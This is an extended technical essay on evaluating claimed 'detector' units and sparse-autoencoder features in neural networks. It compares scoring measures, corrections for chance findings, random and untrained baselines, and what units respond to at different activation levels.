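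This unit's informedness (recall minus the false-positive rate) is 0.82. The highest in the study was 0.91, for another unit that responds to Monarchs. Gale and colleagues report a "false alarm rate" (the share of firings that are wrong) above 99% for both units, which is slightly too high for the second. With an informedness of 0.91, its false-positive rate can be at most 9%, or about 64,800 false alarms. If it also fires on all 1,241 Monarchs, 98.1% of its firings are wrong, and with a lower recall the share would be smaller.

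Both the preprint and the accepted journal manuscript by Gale and colleagues contain the higher figure. The correction hardly affects their argument, but a reader who took 99% as a false-positive rate would think the unit fires on almost everything, when it is below the threshold on at least 91% of photographs without Monarchs.

Gale and colleagues also tested 49 units that Network Dissection had labelled as bus detectors, in VGG-16 and two versions of GoogLeNet. They used 100 photographs from each ImageNet class. Three of the classes are buses (school buses, trolleybuses and minibuses), so there were 300 buses among 100,000 photographs. These are the units with the highest IoU in each network:

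| Network | IoU for buses | Buses in top 100 | Mean on buses | Mean on other photographs | CCMAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, trained on scenes | 0.15 | 53 | 158 | 15 | 0.82 |
| GoogLeNet, trained on scenes | 0.17 | 27 | 41 | 12 | 0.55 |
| GoogLeNet, trained on objects | 0.11 | 0 | 73 | 23 | 0.52 |

An unrelated unit would average 0.3 buses in its top 100, so the VGG-16 unit clearly responds to something associated with buses. But none of the 49 units had more than 58 buses in its top 100, and the last unit in the table had none, even though its average activation was about three times as high for buses as for other photographs.

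For the third comparison, Gale and colleagues synthesised 100 images that strongly activated each unit, for 3,299 units in AlexNet. Five or six people judged whether each unit's images had an object, animal or place in common. Agreement of at least 80% was rare in the hidden layers, occurring for about 4% of units in the last convolutional layer and 3% in the sixth layer. In the output layer, where training assigns a class to every unit, it occurred for 59%.

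The output layer is a useful check on the method because its units have known classes. People recognised no common object for 41% of these units, so they probably missed some hidden detectors too. They were also instructed to answer "no" if the images shared only a colour, shape or texture. The large gap between the layers is therefore more informative than the low percentages.

People's answers often conflicted with the other measures, even for the hidden units they agreed on. In the last convolutional layer, the object they named matched the class of the most strongly activating photograph in 34% of cases and never matched the class with the highest CCMAS. This comparison covers only about 11 units. For one unit, people saw dogs, the top photograph was of a flat-coated retriever, and the class with the highest CCMAS was "monitor".

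### What class labels can miss

Gale and colleagues tested hidden units in convolutional networks trained to classify images and found none that was a good detector of an ImageNet class. They conclude that these networks "do not learn object detectors in their hidden layers", which is a stronger claim than their results support. A unit may instead detect a part, a texture or a broader category, and class labels are a poor test of that.

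About 120 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are dog breeds. Suppose a unit fires on every dog and nothing else, and each class has the same number of photographs. For any single breed, the unit's precision is less than 1%, because its firings on other breeds count as false alarms. Its informedness for that breed is 0.88, and its CCMAS is 0.79. Although the unit detects dogs perfectly, these scores are similar to those of the units that Gale and colleagues reject.

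The choice of labels probably explains much of their disagreement with Zhou and colleagues, who let people name whatever the top images had in common. About 60% of Zhou and colleagues' units reached 75% precision this way. When the only names allowed were ImageNet classes, no unit in AlexNet's last convolutional layer exceeded 77%.

Widening the category to all butterflies does not explain the Monarch unit's activity, however. Unit fc6.1199 is active on about 17% of ImageNet's photographs, but the six butterfly classes make up only about 0.6% of them. The unit must respond to something much more common, perhaps a texture or a combination of colours. Gale and colleagues suggest that it responds to unknown features that are more frequent in Monarchs than in other classes.

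Network Dissection scores the bus units on regions of an image, but an ImageNet photograph has one label for the whole image. If a photograph labelled "traffic light" has a bus in the background, scoring by label counts a unit's correct response to the bus as a false alarm. Finding out how often this happens would require looking at the 47 photographs without a bus label in the VGG-16 unit's top 100.

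But the region scores are not very good either. The unit's IoU of 0.15 corresponds to an F1 of 0.26, so its precision and recall on pixels cannot both be above 26%. On this evidence, I don't think "bus detector" describes the unit well, even if the test on whole photographs was too harsh.

### Labels that are too narrow or too broad

A good score should be highest for the right label. Oikarinen and colleagues tested whether 18 measures have this property. They write each measure as a function of two lists, one with the unit's activation on every input and one with the labels.

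They treat the unit's firing as the truth and the label as the prediction, so their "recall" is the unit's precision and their "precision" is its recall. Their "inverse AUC" is the unit's ROC area, and their "inverse AUPRC" is its precision-recall area.

They start with six images: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A unit fires on the dogs and the cat, so the right label is "pet":

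| Label | Unit's precision | Unit's recall | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Precision is perfect for both "pet" and "animal", so it can't rule out a label that is too broad. Recall is perfect for "dog", "cat" and "pet", so it can't rule out one that is too narrow. Only IoU is higher for "pet" than for every other label.

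Oikarinen and colleagues use two tests to check that a measure's score falls when a unit's label is made worse. In the missing-labels test, they start with the correct label and remove it from a random half of the inputs that have it. In the extra-labels test, they add the label to random inputs until twice as many have it. To pass, a measure's score has to fall by more than 0.001 (on a scale from 0 to 1) for over 90% of units in both tests. The measure also has to pass on simulated units that match their label perfectly, with base rates from about 50% down to 0.01%.

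The real units came from eight sets, including output and hidden units in image classifiers, units for bird attributes, and output units in two GPT-2 models. These are the average results for some of the measures:

| Measure | Fell with missing labels | Fell with extra labels | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99% | 100% | Pass |
| Cosine similarity | 99% | 99% | Pass |
| F1 | 94% | 100% | Pass |
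| IoU | 94% | 100% | Pass |
| Precision-recall area with firing as the truth | 96% | 99% | Pass |
| Unit's precision-recall area | 99% | 96% | Borderline |
| Unit's precision | 99% | 0% | Fail |
| Unit's recall | 46% | 100% | Fail |
| Unit's ROC area | 53% | 100% | Fail |
| Balanced accuracy | 64% | 100% | Fail |
| Difference between means | 60% | 99% | Fail |
| Accuracy | 24% | 70% | Fail |

Only the first five pass. Cosine similarity is correlation computed without first subtracting the average from each list. Balanced accuracy ranks units exactly as informedness does, so informedness has the same weakness.

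Real labels are seldom wrong at random, so Oikarinen and colleagues also tested the measures on an ImageNet classifier using real narrower and broader categories, and the same five passed. The missing-labels test also resembles the case of a polysemantic unit. If a unit fires on lamps and umbrellas but is labeled "lamp", the label covers only some of its firings. A researcher who scores the unit by ROC area may not notice that it also fires on umbrellas.

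Some of the evidence favours IoU by construction, because nobody knows the correct label for a hidden unit and Oikarinen and colleagues used the one with the highest IoU. F1 and IoU did badly on the output units of a scene classifier, where they fell for only 57% of units in the missing-labels test. Correlation fell for at least 97% of units in every set tested.

A threshold that is too high could explain a result like that. When half the labels disappear, F1 changes on average from about 2 × hits / (firings + pattern cases) to 2 × hits / (2 × firings + pattern cases). If the unit fires much less often than the pattern occurs, the two scores are almost equal. For the top 60 activations of unit fc6.1199, F1 would fall only from 0.091 to 0.087. Researchers who use F1 to compare labels should therefore try more than one threshold.

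### Why rare patterns cause the failures

In simulations by Oikarinen and colleagues, most of the failing measures work well when the pattern is common. Suppose a pattern occurs in 1,000 of a million inputs, and a unit fires on exactly those 1,000. Removing half the labels leaves 500 hits and turns the other 500 firings into false alarms. Adding 1,000 random labels instead keeps all 1,000 hits and creates 1,000 misses.

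| Measure | Correct label | Half the labels missing | Twice as many labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Recall | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| F1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Correlation | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| ROC area | 1 | 0.99975 | 0.75 |
| Accuracy | 1 | 0.9995 | 0.999 |

Suppose a unit fires on exactly the 1,000 inputs in a million that contain a pattern, but half of those inputs are missing their labels. Half the firings then count as false alarms, but the ROC area hardly changes, because 500 false alarms among 999,500 inputs without the label is a false-positive rate of only 0.05%. If the pattern occurred in half of all inputs, removing half the labels would raise the false-positive rate to 33% and lower the ROC area to 0.83. The ROC area's insensitivity to false alarms on rare patterns matters most for sparse features, since training encourages them to fire rarely.

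The precision-recall area has the opposite problem. An unrelated unit scores the base rate, so any unit gets a high score on a label that applies to almost every input. If the correct label covers half the inputs, a label about twice as broad covers nearly all of them, and the area stays close to 1. The same can happen with broad labels such as "animal" or "object".

The way researchers sample inputs can also make a good measure fail. Correlation passes the extra-labels test on a random sample. Bills and colleagues, who had GPT-4 describe neurons in GPT-2 XL, instead used a sample that overrepresented strongly activating texts. When Oikarinen and colleagues tested a version with 25 inputs from the top 0.2% of activations and 25 random ones, correlation fell for only 60% of units. If a pattern has a base rate of 0.1%, doubling the number of labeled inputs adds one to the random 25 in only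 about one sample in 40, so the sample almost never contains evidence that the label is too broad. Oikarinen and colleagues think this explains why other researchers found low F1 scores for descriptions that had scored very well.

Generated test images cause missing labels. If a researcher generates pictures of lamps and uses ordinary photographs as the inputs without lamps, some of those photographs will contain unlabeled lamps. Researchers often use the ROC area and the difference between means for this kind of test because a few missing labels barely affect them. For the same reason, these scores can't show that a label is too narrow.

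### Units with a known function

Passing both tests is a minimum requirement, so Oikarinen and colleagues also checked whether the measures can be used to find the right label. They used ten sets of units whose function is known, such as the output units of image classifiers. For each set, they scored every unit with every label and measured how well the scores separated the correct unit-label pairs from the incorrect ones. A result of 1 means every correct pair scored higher than every incorrect pair.

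Correlation had the highest average (0.88), followed by cosine similarity (0.87), the precision-recall area with firing as the truth (0.84), and F1 and IoU (0.81). The unit's recall scored almost as high (0.80), even though recall fails the missing-labels test. The unit's ROC area (0.76), precision-recall area (0.69) and precision (0.67) scored lower.

The differences were larger when the labels included broad categories. For one set of labels, Oikarinen and colleagues added 400 broader categories to the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Correlation scored 0.94, while precision scored 0.08 and the area under the precision-recall curve scored 0.11. Most units probably had perfect or nearly perfect precision for some very broad category, so the correct label scored no higher.

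Cosine similarity has a high average score, but adding a constant to a unit's activations can sharply lower it. When Oikarinen and colleagues added 1 to all activations of the units for bird attributes, cosine similarity fell from about 0.9 to below 0.05, while the other measures did not change. The next layer can cancel such a constant, so it doesn't affect what a unit detects. Correlation avoids the problem by subtracting the average.

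Output units may not be representative of hidden units, as Oikarinen and colleagues acknowledge. Training pushes an output unit towards one class, so its correct label is in the list and usually fits well. For a hidden unit, even the best label on the list may be a bad one. The label with the highest correlation among a thousand is the best candidate, but the unit counts as a detector only if that correlation is reasonably high.

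### Which scores to report together

Precision and recall at the same threshold are the most useful pair, together with the threshold, the base rate and the number of firings. A reader can calculate most of the other scores from them. For example:

false-positive rate = recall × (1 − precision) / precision × base rate / (1 − base rate)

For the lamp unit this gives 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.053, or 2%, as in the original table.

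Results at two or three thresholds are better than results at one because they show whether the unit has a useful range of thresholds. The precision-recall area summarises all thresholds, but it should be reported with the base rate. The ROC area is useful for comparing results between datasets with different base rates, but a high ROC area doesn't imply high precision. Correlation or F1 on a random sample is better than either area for choosing between possible labels. CCMAS and precision among the top activations can help find candidates, but neither can establish that a unit is a detector.

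Published results often omit recall because it takes more labelling than precision. Precision requires labels only for the inputs on which the unit fires, but recall also requires finding the pattern among all the other inputs. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest having people judge the firings to measure precision and using a generative model to produce examples of the pattern to measure recall. Both measurements need to use the same threshold, and generated examples may be easier to detect than natural ones. One could also label a random sample of the inputs on which the unit does not fire, but for a pattern as rare as Monarchs, a sample of 1,000 would contain only one or two examples.

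## Ruling out chance

A unit that detects nothing can still score well by luck, and this becomes more likely as researchers test more units and patterns. Suppose someone tests each of a layer's 4,096 units against 1,000 patterns, which makes about 4.1 million pairs. A test at the 1% significance level passes 1% of unrelated pairs, so even if no unit is related to any pattern, about 41,000 pairs will pass, or about ten patterns per unit.

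### Correcting for the number of tests

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. Keeping the chance of any false pass below 5% across the 4.1 million pairs requires testing each one at a level of about 0.000000012. If the scores of unrelated pairs follow a normal distribution, a pair has to score 5.6 standard deviations above chance to pass, compared with 2.3 at the 1% level.

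Researchers who can tolerate a few mistakes may prefer to control the false-discovery rate, which is the expected share of accepted pairs that are false. The usual method, Benjamini-Hochberg, starts from each pair's p-value, the chance that an unrelated pair would score at least as high. The researcher sorts the pairs from the smallest p-value to the largest. For a target of 10%, they find the last pair in the list for which

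p-value ≤ 10% × (position in the list) / (number of pairs)

and accept that pair and all those before it. At a cutoff of p, unrelated pairs produce at most about 4.1 million × p false passes, and the rule keeps this number below a tenth of the accepted pairs.

Suppose 2,000 of the pairs are real, and their scores average 5 standard deviations above chance, with the same spread as the unrelated pairs:

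| Rule | Level for each pair | Real pairs found | False pairs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% level, no correction | 0.01 | about 1,990 | about 40,900 |
| Bonferroni, 5% | 0.000000012 | about 560 | 0.05 on average |
| False-discovery rate, 10% | about 0.00005 | about 1,730 | about 190 |

Without a correction, 95% of the accepted pairs are false. Bonferroni removes practically all of these but also loses most of the real pairs.

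A pair that passes either correction has met only the loosest standard for a detector, a match better than chance.

### Held-out data and shuffled labels

The simplest safeguard is to choose the pattern on one set of data and score it on another. Suppose a unit is unrelated to 1,000 reasonably common patterns, and a researcher computes its correlation with each on 1,000 inputs. The highest correlation will be about 0.10. The highest among all 4.1 million unit-pattern pairs in the layer will be about 0.16. On new inputs, the correlations for these same pairs will average zero.

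Scoring on held-out data removes the bias from picking the best score, but the results still need a correction for multiple comparisons. If 41,000 pairs that passed by chance are tested on a second dataset, about 410 of them will pass again at the 1% level. Held-out data also can't expose a flaw that both datasets share. If all the lamps in both are indoors, a unit that detects indoor scenes will score well as a lamp detector on both.

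Another safeguard is to shuffle the labels. The researcher randomly reassigns the labels to inputs, keeping the activations fixed, then repeats the whole search and records the best score. After 1,000 shuffles, they know how high the best score tends to be when the labels are unrelated to the activations. If the real best score beats all but ten of the shuffled ones, its p-value is about 1%, already corrected for the size of the search. Unlike the Bonferroni correction, this method also accounts for units that are near copies of one another and therefore not independent.

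When all the tokens in a text share a label, the researcher should shuffle the labels by whole text rather than token by token. Ten texts of 500 tokens each, five of them in French, contain 5,000 tokens but only ten independent cases of "French" or "not French". If the researcher shuffles the labels token by token, almost any unit whose average activation differs from text to text will look significant.

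The Jennifer Aniston study used a version of this test, in which a neuron had to score higher on the pictures being tested than on any of 99 random sets. An unrelated neuron would pass about 1% of the time. If each of the 132 responsive units had one chance to pass, about one would pass by luck. In the study, 51 passed.

Shuffling the labels rules out chance matches, including those that turn up in a long search. It doesn't rule out that the unit detects a related pattern, because shuffling also breaks the link between the labels and that pattern. For example, a unit that detects warm light would score higher on the real "lamp" labels than on any shuffled version of them.

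### Random directions, untrained networks and other seeds

A unit's match with a pattern may be real but unremarkable, because almost any direction in the layer would match the pattern as well. Comparing the unit with random directions tests this. The comparison is fair only if the number of random directions equals the number of units searched, so the best of 4,096 units should be compared with the best of 4,096 random directions. AlexNet's units passed such a test in the rotation experiment. A unit that fails may still carry information about the pattern, but there is then no reason to single it out.

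Researchers can compare a trained network's units with those of an untrained network that has the same architecture but random weights. If the untrained units score as well, the architecture and inputs are enough to explain the result. Le and colleagues' face neuron passed this check. A unit that fails can still be a detector. For example, a random filter with a positive weight on red and negative weights on green and blue detects red patches without any training.

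Researchers can also retrain the network from other random starting weights (seeds) to rule out an accident of one training run. A lamp unit that appears in only one of ten networks may be a good lamp detector in that network, but it is weak evidence that networks of this kind learn lamp detectors.

### Units that respond to number

A dispute about number-selective units shows how much depends on these comparisons. Nasr, Viswanathan and Nieder (2019), in *Number detectors spontaneously emerge in a deep neural network*, trained a convolutional network to sort 1.2 million photographs into 1,000 object categories. They then ran it on 336 images of between 1 and 30 dots or other shapes and recorded the 37,632 units in its last convolutional layer. (These are 768 filters at 49 positions each, so many of the units share their weights.)

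More dots usually cover more of the image, so a unit might respond to area instead of number. Nasr and colleagues therefore made three sets of images. In the first, all dots had about the same radius. In the second, the total area and density of the dots stayed constant as their number changed. In the third, the shapes varied but, for more than four items, the outline around the whole group stayed the same. Each of the 16 numbers appeared in seven images per set.

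For each unit, they ran a two-way analysis of variance, which compares the differences between groups of images with the variation inside each group. They counted a unit as number-selective if its activation depended on number at the 1% level, the image set had no significant effect, and the effect of number did not differ significantly between sets. They found 3,601 such units (9.6%). Each had a preferred number, and its activation fell gradually for smaller and larger numbers, much like the activity of neurons recorded in monkeys.

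Chance can't explain this count. At the 1% level, about 376 of 37,632 unrelated units would pass, or slightly fewer because of the other two conditions. The observed count is almost ten times as high. The analysis assumes that the activations are roughly normal. They aren't, but that probably doesn't produce a tenfold error.

The shape of the responses also helps rule out chance, though less than it appears to. Nasr and colleagues grouped the units by preferred number and averaged their responses to the same images that had determined the preference. This average would peak at the preferred number even if the activations were random, but it would not then fall off gradually on either side.

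They also trained a small second network to judge, from the selective units alone, whether two images contained the same number of dots. It was right for 81% of new pairs, where guessing would give 50%, which is evidence that the units carry information about number. To show that the selective units are special, one would compare them with an equal number of units that failed the selectivity test.

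#### The same units without training

Kim and colleagues found number-selective units in untrained networks. The units' responses were enough to compare two numbers even when the area or size of the dots would have suggested the wrong answer, according to *Emergence of number sense in untrained neural networks* (KAIST Breakthroughs, 2021), a summary from their university. *Number-selective units can spontaneously arise in untrained deep neural networks* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2020), an earlier conference abstract from the group, describes one way to make such a network. The group randomly rearranged the weights in each convolutional layer of a trained AlexNet, which keeps the sizes of the weights but destroys whatever the filters had learned.

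Kim and colleagues trace the preferred numbers to units in earlier layers whose activations only rise or only fall as the number of dots increases. Suppose one unit has activations of 0, 3 and 4 for 1, 8 and 30 dots, and another has 4, 3 and 0. A later unit that adds them has activations of 4, 6 and 4, so its preferred number is 8. Random weights will produce some sums like this.

Zhang and Wu (2020), in *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks*, also found the units in an untrained network but drew the opposite conclusion. With the original seven images per combination of number and set, 12.8% of the units in their untrained network passed, more than the 9.6% in the object-trained one. They considered this absurd and blamed the small number of images. When they repeated the analysis on the trained network with more images, the share fell to about 2% at 20 images per combination and to zero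 at 80. They conclude that the network has no number sense.

Their measurements are useful, but having too few images for so many units doesn't convincingly explain the results. An unrelated unit passes a 1% test about 1% of the time, however many images there are. If the original units had passed by chance, about 1% of the layer would still have passed at 80 images. None did, which suggests that the units respond systematically to something in the images.

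A more likely cause is the requirement that image set have no significant effect on a unit's activation, which is harder to meet with a larger sample. Suppose a unit strongly prefers 4 dots, but its average activation also differs by 0.2 standard deviations between two of the sets. With seven images per combination, each set has 112 images and the difference is about 1.5 standard errors, so the unit usually passes. With 80 images per combination, the difference is about 5 standard errors, so the unit almost always fails, even though its response to number is the same.

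Zhang and Wu also trained a network of the same design to name the number of items, and 68.4% of its units passed the test. About 60% still passed at 100 images per combination, so larger samples don't eliminate units whose response to number really is independent of the image set. But when they made the item sizes 50% more variable, no units passed at 100 images per combination, although the network still named the right number 64.2% of the time, compared with about 6% for guessing among 16 numbers. A network can therefore have information about number even when none of its units pass the test.

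So the units in the object-trained network probably do respond to number, but not to number alone, and the original test used too few images to show this. Nasr and colleagues had also suggested that number selectivity can arise as a by-product of exposure to natural images. The untrained networks weaken that claim, because they contained many number-selective units without any such exposure. A later paper by Nasr and Nieder, *Spontaneous representation of numerosity zero in a deep neural network*, accepts the untrained result and cites it as evidence that number sense comes from mechanisms built into the visual system.

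The term "number detector" also implies more than the analysis measured. A unit that responds most strongly to 4 dots also responds to 2 and 6, and a significant difference between average responses doesn't establish the unit's precision or recall.

Untrained networks don't always match trained ones. *Visual number sense for real-world scenes* (2023) reports that groups of units in a trained AlexNet represent the number of objects in natural scenes differently from those in an untrained one. Whether an untrained network appears to contain detectors also depends on the test. *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks* reports face-selective units in an AlexNet with random weights, using controlled grayscale images of faces, scrambled faces and four kinds of object. In Le and colleagues' study, where neurons had to classify varied photographs, the best untrained neuron did barely better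 than one that never fires.

### Autoencoders on random language models

Sparse features raise the same question, since an autoencoder can produce a dictionary from any network, trained or not. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on several versions of the Pythia language models, which have 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. One version was the trained model. In others, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same average and spread, either everywhere or everywhere except in the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token at the input and output. Another version used the model's initial weights from before training.

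A language model described 100 features from each autoencoder. It then read texts in which some tokens were marked and used each description to judge whether the feature fired on those tokens. Heap and colleagues scored these judgments by the area under the ROC curve. For the largest Pythia model, the scores for the random versions overlapped with those for the trained one.

They also included a control in which a trained model received a new random vector each time a token appeared, so the same word never had the same representation twice. Features from this control scored near chance. The scoring procedure therefore doesn't score every feature highly, and the features of the random models do respond to something describable.

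Often it is a single word. A model with random weights still turns the same token into similar activations each time, and an autoencoder can assign a feature to it. Heap and colleagues measured how many different tokens each feature responds to with entropy:

entropy = −sum over tokens of (token's share of the activation) × log₂(token's share)

A feature that fires on only one token has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, while features of the random models tended to keep firing on one or a few tokens. The control with inconsistent vectors also had consistently high entropy, so high entropy alone doesn't show that features are abstract.

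Heap and colleagues also give a mathematical reason why random layers might keep some structure. Suppose an input x is a sum of a few items from a long list, written x = Dz, where z is mostly zeros and the columns of D are the items' directions. A layer that multiplies x by random weights W produces (WD)z. This changes the directions but not z, so an autoencoder may still be able to find the items. Their experiments with small random networks suggest that these may even make activations sparser. They leave open which effect matters more in language models.

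A high description score is therefore not evidence that a model learned the feature in training, though the feature may still be a detector. A feature that fires on every "the" and nothing else has perfect precision and recall, even in a random network. The results also don't imply that trained models have no more structure to find than random ones, and Heap and colleagues explicitly don't claim this. In their smallest models, the random versions scored noticeably lower than the trained one. They also cite Karvonen and colleagues, who found that autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones.

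### Features that don't recur

Training a second autoencoder on the same model tests whether a feature belongs to the model or to one run of the autoencoder. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier work on this. Paulo and Belrose found that autoencoders trained on the same data from different seeds learn substantially different features. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the features that change carry little information for reconstruction or prediction, and lie in small groups of dimensions that do recur across seeds. The autoencoders may therefore be dividing up the same part of the layer in different ways.

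Ghosh and colleagues varied the amount of data instead, comparing features from autoencoders trained on 5, 25 or 50 million tokens with those from a run on 500 million. Each feature has an encoder direction, which determines when it fires, and a decoder direction, which it adds to the reconstruction. They paired the features of the two runs one to one to maximize total cosine similarity, once using the encoder directions and once using the decoder directions. They counted two features as a strict match only if both pairings put them together and both cosine similarities exceeded 0.7, where 1 means identical directions.

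These are the results for the language model Gemma-2-2B:

| Training tokens | Both pairings agree, ReLU | Strict match, ReLU | Both pairings agree, BatchTopK | Strict match, BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 76% | 28% | 67% | 2% |
| 25 million | 83% | 41% | 80% | 17% |
| 50 million | 85% | 47% | 83% | 29% |

Agreement between the pairings is weak evidence that two features are the same. In one pair with a similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, the automatic description of one feature was about medical topics, while the other feature's was about mathematical expressions and code. In a pair with a similarity above 0.8, both descriptions were about comparative adjectives and adverbs.

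Working out how much of the shortfall comes from the data would require comparing these figures with the match between two 500-million-token runs from different seeds. Two of the three example pairs have the same index number in both dictionaries, which suggests that the runs may have started from the same random weights. If they did, autoencoders with different starting weights would probably match less well.

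The smaller autoencoders can still have detectors even if their match rate is low. Ghosh and colleagues also tested how well a single feature predicts a chosen concept, and accuracy was broadly similar at every budget. Two autoencoders can each have a good feature for French text even if most of their other features differ. A useful way to check a claim about one feature is to find its closest match in another autoencoder and compare the two features' precision and recall on the same labelled inputs.

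### Knockoff features

Sparse features often correlate with one another, which makes it harder to find the ones related to a pattern. If a feature for "wonderful" predicts positive film reviews, any feature that tends to fire alongside it will seem to predict them too, even if it adds no information beyond the first. Testing against shuffled labels doesn't reveal this problem, because the second feature's correlation with the label is real.

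*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) adapts a statistical method that addresses chance findings. For every feature, the method generates a "knockoff", an artificial feature with the same correlations with the other features but no information of its own about the label. A classifier then receives the features and their knockoffs together. Each feature's score, W, is the size of its weight in the classifier minus the size of its knockoff's weight.

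If a feature adds nothing, it is as likely to lose to its knockoff as to beat it, so W is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of strongly negative scores therefore estimates how many strongly positive ones are luck. For a false-discovery rate of 10%, the method uses the smallest cutoff t for which

(1 + number of features with W ≤ −t) / (number of features with W ≥ t) ≤ 0.1

Enkhbayar applied this to a Pythia model with 70 million parameters, using 4,096 sentences from film reviews, labelled positive or negative. From the dictionary's 32,768 features, he tested the 512 with the highest average activation. The cutoff was 0.158, and 129 features passed. The formula implies that at most 11 features scored −0.158 or lower. If the method's assumptions hold, no more than about 13 of the 129 would be false discoveries on average.

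One of those assumptions is doubtful here. The knockoffs must follow the same joint distribution as the real features, but Enkhbayar generated them from a normal distribution, and sparse features are often exactly zero. For example, the feature with the third-highest score fires on only 5% of the sentences. No normal distribution resembles that, so the 10% is an approximation of unknown quality. He also used only one model and one random seed, and another draw of knockoffs could select somewhat different features.

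Enkhbayar describes the features that failed the test as noise or spurious correlations, which goes too far. A feature can fail because another feature carries the same information, because its effect is too small to detect with 4,096 sentences, or because it detects something unrelated to sentiment, such as the names of actors. Choosing the 512 most active features also excludes most detectors of rare patterns before the test begins.

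A feature that passes helps to predict sentiment when the classifier already has the other features, but that doesn't make it a sentiment detector. The top feature fires on 74% of the sentences, so it may have high recall for positive sentences, but if half of the sentences were positive, its precision could be at most 68%. The correction covers 512 features and only one pattern, so someone who repeated the procedure for 1,000 patterns would need to control the false discoveries across all of them.

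## What a unit responds to below the threshold

Network Dissection's threshold excludes 99.5% of a unit's activations, so its labels don't describe what the unit responds to below that threshold. Scores such as correlation use every activation but reduce them to one number. Neither approach can show the activation level at which a unit switches from responding to lamps, for example, to responding to something else.

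### Labelling one band at a time

To find out, researchers can sort the inputs into bands of activation, label a random sample from each band, and plot the pattern's share against activation. Suppose a lamp unit fires on 10,000 images, and someone labels 100 images from each of four bands (the numbers are invented):

| Activation | Images | Lamps in the sample | Estimated lamps in the band | Share of total activation |
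|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 6,000 | 10 of 100 | 600 | 18% |
| 1 to 3 | 2,500 | 40 of 100 | 1,000 | 30% |
| 3 to 6 | 1,000 | 80 of 100 | 800 | 27% |
| Above 6 | 500 | 98 of 100 | 490 | 24% |

At activations above 6, the unit looks like an excellent lamp detector, but only 29% of all its firings are on lamps. A threshold of 3 raises precision to 86% but excludes 1,600 of the 2,890 lamps.

The 29% comes from weighting each band's share by the number of images in the band. Averaging the four shares equally would give 57%, because the small top band would count as much as the large bottom one. The bottom band also needs the largest sample. With 10 lamps in 100 images, the true share could easily be anywhere from 5% to 17%, a difference of about 700 lamps.

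Lamps account for about 60% of the unit's total activation, assuming lamps and other images have the same average activation within each band. This figure is more relevant than the 29% for studying what the unit passes to the next layer, because that layer receives the activation itself rather than a yes-or-no value.

### A feature for Arabic script

One sparse feature in a small, single-layer language model responds to Arabic script, which is easy to label automatically because its characters have their own codes. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the model's training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature fires. That share is 25% when the feature is barely active and 98% when its activation is above 5. Since the share is higher for strong activations, Arabic script must account for more than 81% of the feature's total activation.

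The weakest firings are informative even though three out of four are wrong. The 25% that are correct is about 190 times the base rate, and the likelihood ratio for the weakest band is about 256. If the ratio were the same in a collection where 10% of tokens were in Arabic script, 97% of the weakest firings would be correct. How much weak activations look like noise can therefore depend on how common the pattern is in the probe dataset.

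Labelling errors also cause some apparent false alarms. Another feature in the same model responds to DNA sequences. All ten randomly chosen examples with an activation above 6 were DNA, but at lower activations the feature often fired on text that the automatic rule for labelling DNA did not count. Researchers read a sample of the texts where the feature and the rule disagreed, and all but two were DNA. The rule had missed sequences containing a space, such as "TGG AGT".

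For a broader check, each unit's activations were divided into 11 bands of equal width, and one of the researchers scored 412 bands from 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which. Strong bands fitted the proposed description better than weak ones, possibly because the features' directions are slightly off. If a learned direction has a cosine similarity of 0.9 with the ideal one, an unrelated pattern that lies along the part of the learned direction perpendicular to the ideal can activate the feature at up to 44% of the pattern's own strength. Unrelated patterns would then appear among the feature's weak activations but not its strong ones.

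Weak activations have little effect on this model's output, because each feature's contribution is almost proportional to its activation. In a model with more layers, later neurons could amplify a weak activation.

### A separate explanation for each range

For image networks, La Rosa and colleagues automated the search for what a unit responds to at each activation strength. They divide all of a unit's nonzero activations into five clusters with K-means, which groups each activation with the nearest cluster average, so each cluster covers a continuous range. For each range, they search for the logical formula of up to three patterns with the highest IoU. They prefer clusters to fixed percentiles because a percentile boundary can split the activations for one pattern between two ranges. With 10 or 15 clusters, most formulas were repeats.

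Their main results are for the last layer of a scene-trained ResNet. A "default" formula here is one that the search also returns when activations are random, usually a list of colours such as "black OR blue OR grey":

| Range | Average IoU | Precision | Recall | Units with a default formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 0.27 | 54% | 34% | 93% |
| 2 | 0.15 | 49% | 18% | 37% |
| 3 | 0.12 | 33% | 16% | 1% |
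| 4 | 0.10 | 25% | 15% | 0% |
| 5 (highest) | 0.09 | 22% | 18% | 0% |

(La Rosa and colleagues call precision "activation coverage" and recall "detection accuracy".)

The lowest range has the best scores and the least informative formulas. A formula that covers 54% of pixels would match the average precision, recall and IoU for that range even if the unit fired on a random 34% of pixels. When La Rosa and colleagues ran the method on untrained networks, every range got a formula of this kind. They call such ranges "unspecialized activations".

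Whether a range of activations gets a default formula depends on how close the activations are to zero, not on their rank. In a DenseNet layer without a ReLU, activations can be negative, so those near zero fall in the middle range. In that layer, 95% of units had a default formula for the middle range and only 5% had one for the lowest. A range with a default formula may still be meaningful, because the unit could be responding to something the dataset has no label for.

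#### How the labels change with the threshold

La Rosa and colleagues also found that as they lowered a single threshold from the top 0.5% of activations to the top 50%, colours became more common among the best labels and objects became rarer. They conclude that neurons recognise different patterns at different activation levels.

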